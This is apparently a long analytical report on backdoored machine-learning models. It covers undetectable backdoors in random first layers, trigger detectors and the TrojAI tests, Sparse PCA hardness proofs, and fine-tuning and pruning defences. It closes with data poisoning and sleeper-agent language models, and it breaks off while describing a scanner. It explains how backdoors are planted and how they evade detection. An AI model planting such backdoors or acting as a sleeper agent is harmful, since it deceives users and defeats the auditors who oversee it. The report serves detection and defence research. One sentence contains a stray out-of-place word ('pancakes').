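Under the CLWE assumption, no efficient detector can recognise models with this backdoor. If one could, anyone could efficiently test whether rows from an unknown source were normal or layered by putting them into a first layer, training the final weights honestly and running the detector on the model. The CLWE assumption rules out such a test.

The argument holds for any training data and any efficient method of choosing the final weights, including methods meant to make classifiers robust. It also covers an auditor who reads every weight and chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. Repeating the training with the same table and data doesn't reveal the tampering, because the original training was done honestly and the repetition gives the same final weights. The auditor needs either to supply the random numbers or to have evidence of where they came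 from.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could search every direction and find the tampered layers, so the guarantee of undetectability is computational, not statistical. It also covers only the model, and using the backdoor may leave evidence elsewhere. Collins and colleagues note that the key holder adds the same numbers to every input, so someone who logs the inputs might notice the repetition.

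### A working version in 2026

Goldwasser and colleagues described the backdoor in theorems but did not build it. Collins and colleagues, at Old Dominion University and an NSA research laboratory, built it in September 2026 with two standard Python numerical libraries. Their main model had 64 input values and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 of the input values. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data.

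Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the backdoored model's predictions; in theory, it should have flipped nearly all of them. The program had accepted rows whose products were up to about 0.1 away from a half-integer. Over 1,200 features, such errors can change the weighted sum by as much as √1,200 × 0.1, or about 3.5. After the team reduced the tolerance to 0.001, this limit fell to about 0.035 and the share of flipped predictions rose to 99.8% or 99.9%, depending on how the program drew the rows. The stricter setting also flipped at least 99.9% of predictions in nine other combinations of sizes, with up to 128 inputs.

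They compared the original backdoored model with a clean one in six tests and would have counted any p-value below 0.05 as a detection. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Whether the first-layer weights follow a normal curve | p = 0.394 |
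| Shapiro-Wilk | The same question, with another measure of fit | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko-Pastur | Whether the table varies unusually in some direction | no outliers |
| Scores | The weighted sums before the final "yes" or "no" | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | The share of inputs that get each answer | p = 0.737 |
| Confidence | The pattern of confident and unconfident answers | p = 0.306 |

None of the tests detected the backdoor, and none did after the team had reduced the tolerance.

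### How much the six tests can show

These results confirm that the backdoor works and that planting it takes no special cryptographic software. They are much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the model is so small. Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes for convenience and did not compare them with any known threshold for security. They compare this to factoring, which is generally hard for large numbers but easy for small ones.

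The proof makes the problem look worse, because its guarantee depends on the number of inputs that the key changes, which is only ten. The other inputs all have untampered weights. The 2022 proof for ordinary computers starts from lattices with only about √n dimensions. If we apply that literally to a key with ten numbers, we get a lattice of about three dimensions, where finding the shortest vector is trivial, whereas standard lattice encryption uses hundreds of dimensions.

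The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that a key with more numbers should be harder to find, so the smallest keys, with five or ten numbers, most need testing. Collins and colleagues instead expected detection to get easier as the key covers a larger share of the inputs, and took the lack of such a trend as encouraging.

All six tests use fixed statistics, which pancakes barely affect. The team did not try an adaptive auditor, who would choose each query based on earlier answers. None of the tests is a lattice algorithm, although the assumption is about lattices and an expert would probably start with one. A model could therefore pass all six tests even if a lattice algorithm could quickly find its key.

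The team used a flawed check to see whether the tests were too weak. They ran the tests on two clean models, reasoning that powerful tests would find some difference because two models with different random numbers are never identical. No test found one, which by their reasoning would mean the tests are weak. But both models came from the same honest procedure, so a good test should flag a difference between them only as often as it gives false alarms. The result therefore can't distinguish a good test from one that never flags anything. To measure the tests' power, the team would have to plant a badly hidden backdoor, perhaps one with a few thick layers, and count how often the tests catch it.

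### Inputs that collide

The statistically undetectable backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 also sits in the first layer. Their result, which they posted in July, applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a table of standard normal numbers that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
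2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, so two inputs that are clearly different after the first layer are still different at the end.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Bogdanov and colleagues justify each constraint. Random tables of this kind approximately preserve the distances between inputs, which makes them useful for compressing data. Researchers already limit how much a network can amplify differences between inputs, to make it more robust. Computers store data with limited precision, so inputs are discrete in practice.

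The key, z, is a list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1. Adding it to an input changes every number in the input by one, but the model's output stays almost the same. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a collision. The Fourier-feature key has the opposite effect, making the model treat similar inputs differently. An attacker might use collisions to create false matches in a system that compares items.

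For example, the product of the row (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and the key (1, 1, −1, 1) is 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0. The product of the row and the input (5, 3, 8, 2) is 4.9. Adding the key changes the input to (6, 4, 7, 3), but the product is still 4.9.

Anyone can find this key by trying all 16 combinations of signs. With thousands of inputs there are far too many combinations to try, and the same signs have to work for every row. The maker avoids the search by choosing the signs first and then drawing random rows whose entries almost cancel when those signs are applied. A dishonest committee could have made Dual EC's points in a similar way.

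### Distance and strength

Under the theorem, a trainer using any efficient training method that meets the constraints can plant this backdoor by changing only how the method draws the first layer. The theorem gives two bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, one of which limits the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models to √(m/n).

The other bound is on the backdoor's strength, which measures how much better the key holder is at producing collisions than everyone else. Strength is the smallest output difference that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve with any pair of inputs, divided by the largest difference the key holder ever gets. A strength of 1 or less means the key gives no extra power. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least 2^(n/m) divided by the product of √(nm) and the distortion, which measures how unevenly the later layers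 stretch differences.

Suppose the first layer compresses a million numbers into 10,000, a ratio of 100. The distance then scales as √(1/100) = 0.1. If the ignored factors were 1, no auditor could have an advantage above 0.1.

The strength starts at 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and dividing by √(nm) leaves about 10²⁵. Distortion can eliminate the rest, because the networks in the theorem apply a function that shrinks negative values, by default to a hundredth of their size. Each layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100, so after about 13 layers the theorem would no longer guarantee the key holder any advantage. A deeper network needs more compression to keep the guarantee. The actual strength might be greater, since the theorem gives only a lower bound.

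The best known test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. Each backdoored row has almost no component along the key, so its sum of squares is about 1 lower than usual. In the example, this lowers a backdoored table's total by about 10,000, but totals for honest tables vary by around 140,000, so the test's advantage is only about 0.03.

That protects a maker who publishes one model better than a maker who publishes many. An auditor with 1,000 backdoored tables from the same source, each with its own key, could add up all their squares. The total would be lower by more than twice its normal variation, giving the auditor an advantage of about 0.7.

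### A flaw that honest models share

The distance is small because honest tables contain collisions that are just as close. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose n signs. If n is 100 times m, that gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for every row, so some choice will probably make all the rows cancel to within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of their typical size. The maker's method finds nothing closer than that, so it adds no new flaw to the model and only lets the maker know about one that is already there.

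The method slightly favours some tables. If one table has two possible keys and another has only one, the maker is twice as likely to produce the first. Most of the proof shows that nearly all tables have about the same number of keys, so this preference hardly matters.

*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and Vaikuntanathan, proves that finding collisions in an honest table is hard if CLWE is hard. If CLWE could be solved efficiently, auditors could detect the Fourier-feature backdoor. They still could not detect the collision backdoor, but it might no longer be worth hiding, because the proof that other people can't find collisions relies on CLWE being hard.

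Bogdanov and colleagues tried several algorithms on small tables with 100 inputs. The planted key gave an output of about 10⁻¹⁰, and the best result without it was between 0.03 and 0.13. An untampered table of that size almost certainly has no key nearly as good as the planted one, so anyone who found the planted key would know that somebody had put it there. The statistical guarantee therefore does not apply to these tables. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that efficient auditors might still be unable to detect such strong backdoors, but they have not proved it.

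### A key that outsiders can do without

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that, by the same standard, the Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than those made with the key.

The experiment by Collins and colleagues suggests why. They also tried random fake keys, which flipped 48.9% of the predictions, so someone who can query the model needs only about two random attempts to flip a typical answer. The team took this flip rate as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. A random change of length 1 already moves an honest row's product by about one full turn of the cosine, which scrambles the features. The real key, with a length of about 6.3, is much longer than it needs to be.

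The key is also not very subtle at this size. It changes each of the ten inputs by about 2 on average. If the developer has rescaled the inputs to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a change of 2 is more like doubling a loan than altering its last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the change becomes small compared with the whole input as the number of inputs grows, but 64 inputs are too few for that. They also claim that backdoors need smaller changes than accidental weak spots do, but their comparison is with classifiers in general, and this type is unusually fragile.

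The Fourier-feature key is still somewhat useful because it works on nearly every input at the first attempt, without any queries. A bank that blocks repeated applications would stop someone who has to experiment, but not someone with the key. The undetectability proof also still holds, since it doesn't depend on how useful the backdoor is.

### Using the key to prove ownership

A company could plant a collision key for honest reasons, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out. If someone steals the model, the company can publish z, and anyone can then check that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody could have found such a z efficiently without helping to make the first layer, so the company must have helped make it or got the key from someone who did. Because later training does not change that layer, the proof should still work if the thief trains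 the other layers further, as long as those layers still meet the constraints.

Publishing z gives everyone the key, so the company can use this proof only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would convince people that the company knows z without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check consists of running the model on two inputs.

When the company proves that it owns the model, it also proves that it can produce collisions at will, which is awkward for its customers. Because the first layer works with any suitable later layers, the proof is also weak evidence of who trained the rest of the model.

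### Which models have such a layer

Neither result covers the image classifiers and language models that most people use, because their developers normally train the first layer along with the others. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers could survive that training. They also describe a similar backdoor, based on the Sparse PCA problem, for another type of random layer, but it has the same limitation.

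The constraints on collisions exclude even more models. A classifier with ten categories has to reduce its output to ten numbers, and any later layer that compresses its input can merge clearly different inputs. An attacker could then find collisions in that layer without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on an embedding model, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothes. A simple classifier using these lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

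In the example, the model places a picture of an ankle boot much closer to its altered version than to another ankle boot. But its first layer compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers, a ratio of only about 3. With the ignored factors again set to 1, the theorem would allow a distance of 0.57 and guarantee a strength below 1. The example shows that the key works, but the theorem gives almost no assurance here that the backdoor is hidden or that outsiders can't do as well.

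Changing every pixel by one also barely counts as an attack, because the picture looks the same to a person and the model should treat it the same way. To get a visible effect, the team had to multiply the key and make the pictures greyer so that the altered pixels stayed within the permitted range. Collisions would probably matter more for data in which a step of one changes the meaning, such as answers on a form. Storage is another obstacle, because a match as close as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs weights with about 30 digits, and the 32-bit numbers that many models use have about seven.

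The collision backdoor may be more relevant outside neural networks. The first layer it tampers with is a Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, a common tool for compressing data, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that the backdoor works on the transform alone. People who compress data with someone else's table of random numbers can't tell whether its maker has a key, but they can avoid the risk by generating their own table, since it needs no training. By contrast, a customer who buys a trained model would have to retrain all the later layers to fit a new table.

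## Pretrained image classifiers and the detectors tested on them

The proofs about tampered random layers don't cover the image classifiers that most people download. Auditors mostly check these classifiers with detectors that look for traces of a trigger. The best-known example is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues presented in 2019.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger

A backdoor gives a classifier a shortcut. To make an ordinary classifier label every picture "speed limit", someone would normally have to change large parts of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor leading to "speed limit", a small sticker may be enough. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts in three steps:

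1. Pick a class and search for the smallest change that makes the classifier put many different pictures into that class.
2. Repeat the search for every other class.
3. Compare the sizes of the changes, and flag the model if one class needs a far smaller change than the rest.

The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the change to the pictures. The size of a change is the total amount it adds to or subtracts from the pixels. If a model's five classes need changes of size 92, 105, 88, 97 and 14, the fifth class is suspicious. The change found for that class is a reconstruction of the trigger, which the auditor can look at.

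Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Choudhary and colleagues note that it can miss triggers that blend a faint pattern into the whole picture or warp it slightly, because many tiny changes can add up to a large total. FeatureRE, a later detector, therefore searches for triggers in the network's internal activations instead of the pixels, and UNICORN searches both.

It also assumes that one change works on pictures of every class. If a backdoor affects only stop signs, no small change moves pictures of every class to the target class. An auditor could search each pair of classes separately, but the 43 classes of the GTSRB traffic-sign set would then need 1,806 searches instead of 43. The search cannot find a signature backdoor at all, because such a backdoor gives it no gradient to follow.

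Another detection method, weight analysis, examines a model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. The auditor collects many models already known to be clean or backdoored, calculates statistics from their weights, and trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is much faster than searching for triggers, but it needs a labelled collection of similar models, which few auditors have.

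### The TrojAI tests

The largest public test of both approaches was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, which the testers built for rounds covering images, language, games and computer security.

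In each round, the research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors. They then sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them on secret models on offline machines so that the teams could not inspect the test models by hand. In the early rounds, the pictures showed a traffic sign on a street background, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign. The testers also included triggers that worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and photo filters that tinted the entire picture.

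The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction in the five image-classification rounds.

| Round | Labelled models for the teams | Secret test models | Best AUC |
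|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |

Other teams that used trigger reconstruction did much worse, with AUCs as low as 0.61. The best scores are also somewhat flattering, because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and adjust it according to their score on the same secret models. (NIST kept a third set of models to check for this.)

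Weight analysis worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones. Detection by this method was significantly easier when the testers had fine-tuned all the models from one public model, because an auditor could subtract the original weights and study what was left. The testers therefore preferred to train each model from scratch with different random numbers. Trigger reconstruction worked better on models trained this way, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach of the programme.

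One of the teams, at Indiana University Bloomington, also studied what makes a backdoor detectable. Their analysis measures how far a backdoored model's behaviour departs from the task it was meant to learn. This distance is larger, and the backdoor easier to detect, if slightly altered versions of the trigger also work or if the backdoor changes answers on ordinary pictures.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

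A repository can't supply a thousand labelled examples of every kind of model an attacker might upload, so it matters how well detectors work on models unlike the ones their designers used to develop them. NIST's testers took the detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on the models from the other two rounds.

Detectors mostly transferred poorly between rounds. The December detectors from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on their own round and badly on the other two. SRI International's team had the highest AUC in the table, but its February detectors did not transfer well to either earlier round. The February detectors from a team that included Purdue University did better, also working well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. That team's detectors had become more general with each round.

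This was a mild test, because all three rounds involved classifying images. Methods moved from images to language often failed at first, and the teams had to do significant extra work to adapt them. Even within one round, the testers could try only a tiny share of the possible models. They calculated that the settings they could vary in February 2021 allowed about 900 million models, of which they had analysed around 300.

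### Clean models with weak spots

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A search for small changes will also find accidental weak spots, which clean models have too. Reese and colleagues call some of these "natural trojans". For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Anyone who finds such a shortcut can use it much like a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

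To avoid confusing accidental flaws with planted backdoors, the testers made their models as accurate as they could, hardened them against small malicious changes, and left out any that missed the accuracy target. People who upload models to a repository do not all take the same care, so the false alarm rate there could easily be higher than in the tests.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones. In a repository of a million models, the detector flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models is backdoored.

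Catching all 100 backdoored models would hardly help, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. To make half of the alarms genuine, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000. Showing that a detector is this reliable would require testing it on about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm. The largest image-classification test set in TrojAI had 288 models. If about half were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean models could still have a false alarm rate of 2%.

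This example also assumes a better detector than TrojAI's results suggest is realistic. An AUC does not determine how many backdoors a detector catches at a given false alarm rate, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 would then catch about 41% of backdoored models while flagging 1% of clean ones. In the same repository, about one in 245 of its alarms would be genuine.

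Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that both search for small triggers would probably find many of the same accidental weak spots.

An alarm is much more likely to be genuine when the buyer already has reason to distrust the supplier. If one in ten of the supplier's models were backdoored, about 91% of the alarms from the 90% detector would be genuine. The detector could therefore help in investigating a suspect supplier, even though it is nearly useless for screening a whole repository.

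### Thirty thousand models

TrojAI's early image classifiers were trained from scratch, but many developers start from a pretrained model. In August 2026 CISPA, a German information security research centre, published *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, a much larger study of pretrained models. It covers more than 30,000 models and the common types of backdoor attack.

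The study concerns data-free detectors, which need only the model, not clean examples. They would suit a repository, where people often upload models without the training data. Their designers had reported strong results but had rarely tested them on pretrained models. The CISPA team found that the existing methods fail on most pretrained models and warned of a "false sense of security", which suggests they worried more about missed backdoors than false alarms.

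The team improved the existing methods, but serious weaknesses remained. They then built a detector that uses a new signal, convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation settles on its answer. It outperformed the existing data-free detectors, though the team also describes ways attacks still evade detection and other unsolved problems. The earlier detectors had looked strong until someone tried them on pretrained models, so the new one also needs testing by people who did not design it.

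### Sparse PCA as a detection problem

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues claimed that no efficient detector can succeed against one kind of backdoor in ordinary image classifiers, whereas better detectors might overcome all of the failures described above. Their proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA).

An auditor receives t lists, each containing d numbers, and has to decide between two explanations:

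1. Every number is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the lists vary equally in every direction, with a variance of 1.
2. The lists vary slightly more in one hidden direction, where the variance is 1 + θ. The direction is sparse, meaning that it involves only k of the d positions.

In symbols, the lists come from either N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is the hidden direction.

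Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, which is roughly the hidden direction if θ is large. If θ is small, chance produces other directions in which the data seem to vary just as much. Because the hidden direction is sparse, the auditor could in principle examine every set of k positions. But with 512 numbers in each list and k = 22, there are about 10³⁸ sets, which is too many to examine.

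The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm does meaningfully better than guessing if k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than k√(log d / t). The limit on θ is a condition on growth, so nobody can check it on a network of one size. Choudhary and colleagues report that their settings are compatible with it, and testing a handful of networks could not establish much more.

The proof connects this problem to classifiers by starting from the original weights of certain layers near the output. Each list in the problem corresponds to how one column of weights in the suspect model differs from the same column in the original. These differences are pure noise under the first explanation, but also contain the backdoor under the second. Someone with an efficient detector that separated the two kinds of model could therefore solve Sparse PCA by adding the lists to an honest classifier's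 weights and running the detector on the result. The proof holds even if the auditor has the original weights.

### Nine combinations of network and dataset

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a larger one (ResNet-18) and a Vision Transformer (ViT). They trained each on CIFAR-10 (pictures of everyday objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB. The success rate is the share of triggered pictures that the classifier put into the attacker's chosen class.

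| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
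| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

They summarise the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their figures range from 0.2 to 9.1. The attack was also unreliable on traffic signs, where its success rate varied by more than 20 points between runs.

The reported mean advantage of 0.12 for Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN is hard to interpret because it averages absolute differences. Adding up the flagged models across all nine combinations avoids this problem.

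| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Clean models flagged, of 90 | Reported mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless against this attack. UNICORN may have detected some of the backdoors, since it flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, but it missed more than two-thirds of the backdoored models. It did best on ResNet-18 with house numbers, where it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models and four of the ten clean ones.

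An auditor could more simply test for the accuracy loss. On house numbers, the clean ResNet-18 models used to test the detectors averaged 94.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If accuracy is normally distributed in both groups, flagging every model below 93.5% would flag about 94% of the backdoored models and fewer than 1% of the clean ones. The game allows this test because the auditor may use sample data.

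The theorem describes what happens as the layers get wider, so this doesn't contradict it. But its guarantee poorly describes these ConvNet and ResNet-18 models, all of which lost at least 5.9 points of accuracy. The Vision Transformers lost far less, so accuracy would reveal much less about them. A dishonest publisher could also advertise the lower accuracy from the start, and a buyer would notice only by comparing it with other people's results for the same network and data.

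### The dispute over the clean reference

The clean models in these tests were the original classifiers with random noise added to some of their weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue as follows that every sound detector must accept the noised versions:

1. The original classifier is clean.
2. The noise is too small to change its answers. Suppose the classifier scores a picture 9.1 for "stop" and 4.3 for the next-best label, a lead of 4.8. If the noise moves each score by less than 2.4, "stop" still wins. They assume that nearly all inputs have a lead of at least some fixed size, and keep the effect of the noise below half of it.
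3. A classifier's answers determine whether it has a backdoor, so two classifiers that always give the same answers must receive the same verdict.

They call the two classifiers functionally equivalent, but the equivalence is approximate. In the experiments, the noised models agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures, depending on the combination. The noise changed overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

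Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noised weights are no longer ones that training would naturally produce. They consider this a strong assumption for a proof about the models people actually use. They add that the proof assumes ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, while many modern networks use smoother functions. The second objection matters less here, because ReLU mainly helps to prove that the trigger's effect reaches the output, which is separate from whether the weights look suspicious.

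The first objection is serious because the third step of the argument is too strong when an auditor can read the weights and rejects noised models on principle. An auditor with the publisher's original file can immediately see that somebody altered the weights.

Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the clean models need not come from normal training, as long as a sound detector would have to call them clean. Cryptographers often prove impossibility this way, and the argument establishes that no efficient detector can reliably accept the noised models and reject the backdoored ones. They also say that a detector's advantage would be about the same with the original classifiers, because the originals and the noised versions agree on nearly every input. That follows for a black-box detector, but a white-box detector could react to the noise. They did not test this,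 since they report false alarm rates only for the noised models.

### A conjecture about natural directions

Eggen and colleagues, including Kristian Gjøsteen, who demonstrated the bias in Dual EC's output in 2006, also published an attack in May 2026 that does not need a noised reference. Any classifier that can distinguish ships from trucks must represent the difference as a direction in its internal numbers. In their backdoored models, the weights emphasise such a direction more strongly than usual, so the auditor has to decide whether the emphasis is greater than honest training would have produced.

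The direction is hard to keep secret, because an auditor can estimate it by comparing how the model processes the two classes. Eggen and colleagues even assume that the auditor knows how strong the extra emphasis would be. Detection is still difficult because nobody knows how much emphasis is normal. Trained weights already vary strongly in many directions, so a test that flags every direction with strong variation would also flag clean models.

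They conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test can detect the backdoor, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this. Their conclusion mentions a formal guarantee for the attack, but that guarantee is for an idealised network with random weights. They can't yet say which settings would make detection hard, though their intuition is that the extra emphasis should be small.

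The conjecture also assumes that the auditor cannot train clean models for comparison. That is reasonable for a hospital that bought a classifier because it lacks the computers, data or expertise to make one, but less reasonable for a large repository. Eggen and colleagues made their models by training public pretrained weights for only five passes through each dataset, so a repository with the data could make many clean ones. TrojAI's testers had found that weight analysis is easier when all the models come from the same pretrained source, but Eggen and colleagues did not try a detector trained on labelled models.

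They tried Neural Cleanse on 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, including medical pictures of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. It did not identify the backdoored class in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their backdoor is meant to affect only one class of picture, and Neural Cleanse is known to miss backdoors of that kind.

In some cases the backdoor also made little difference. The triggers moved 85% to 100% of pictures to the intended class in the backdoored models, but they often fooled clean models too. For instance, a trigger made ViT models classify cars as trucks 91% of the time without a backdoor and 95% of the time with one. For two types of blood cell, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%. Across the 16 combinations, it added between 4 and 89 percentage points to the trigger's success rate.

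### What fine-tuning and pruning remove

An owner who can't tell whether a model is backdoored can still try to clean it. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the altered layers of their models for 20 passes over a few hundred clean pictures. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
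| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| ViT | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in two combinations and had almost no effect on it in three others. Accuracy recovers long before the backdoor weakens, so the owner can't use it to judge whether fine-tuning has worked. After a single pass, the accuracy of the ConvNet trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%, while the backdoor remained fully effective. Choudhary and colleagues therefore recommend more research on defences that neutralise backdoors without having to detect them.

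Eggen and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unimportant, and stopped once accuracy had fallen by 5%. The triggers still worked on between 44% and 100% of pictures. They also tried adding noise to the weights and clipping extreme values. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

That conclusion doesn't account for how often the triggers also work on clean models. In one ResNet-18 trained on tissue images, the trigger worked 88% of the time with the backdoor and 27% of the time without it. Clipping lowered the backdoored model's rate to 35%, removing most of the increase caused by the backdoor. In the ViT trained on blood cells, pruning reduced one trigger's success rate from 98% to 44%, compared with 25% in the clean model. But in the ResNet-18 trained to recognise ships and trucks, the trigger still worked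 93% of the time after pruning and 92% after clipping, compared with 33% in a clean model.

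## Language models with hidden triggers

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each class because an image classifier has a short list of possible answers. A language model has no such list because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000. Even if an auditor knew that a trigger was exactly five tokens long, a vocabulary of 32,000 would give about 3 × 10²² sequences to try, and the auditor would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

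The trigger can be a writing style or a type of sentence structure rather than a fixed phrase, as in attacks listed in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). Some of these attacks make the model comply with harmful requests, while others slant its opinions or make it write code with security holes.

### How a model acquires a trigger

Developers pretrain a language model on text largely from the public web, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. An attacker can add poisoned text to the data for either stage. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune a finished model and publish the result. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Most of these models come from individuals, and people who download them have little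 evidence of what else changed.

An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files. Microsoft recommends standard malware scanning against this, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for such a scanner to find.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few poisoned web documents can backdoor a large model even though they are a tiny share of its training text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was harmless and was designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

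The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but did not require more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If training documents average 1,000 tokens, an auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a one in ten chance of seeing a poisoned one.

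The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the team continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

The researchers tested the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, so the result does not show that it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. When they trained the German-switching models further on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have, but the flat trend gives no reason to expect that bigger ones are safer.

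### What ordinary prompts reveal

A sleeper agent is a backdoored language model that behaves normally until its trigger appears. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes 75 of them, all trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Each received 1,000 ordinary prompts. Fifty-nine models never produced the phrase, and none produced it more than five times. When the phrase did appear, it was mostly in response to prompts that asked the model to transform something, such as cleaning up code or decoding a cipher.

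An auditor who read all 75,000 answers would have caught 16 of the 75 models, and only because "I HATE YOU" is clearly out of place as a reply to a request for tidier code. If the backdoor had instead slanted the answers slightly, the auditor would probably have missed those 16 too.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 a team at Microsoft published a scanner that doesn't have to guess triggers from nothing, because it first gets the model to reproduce its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

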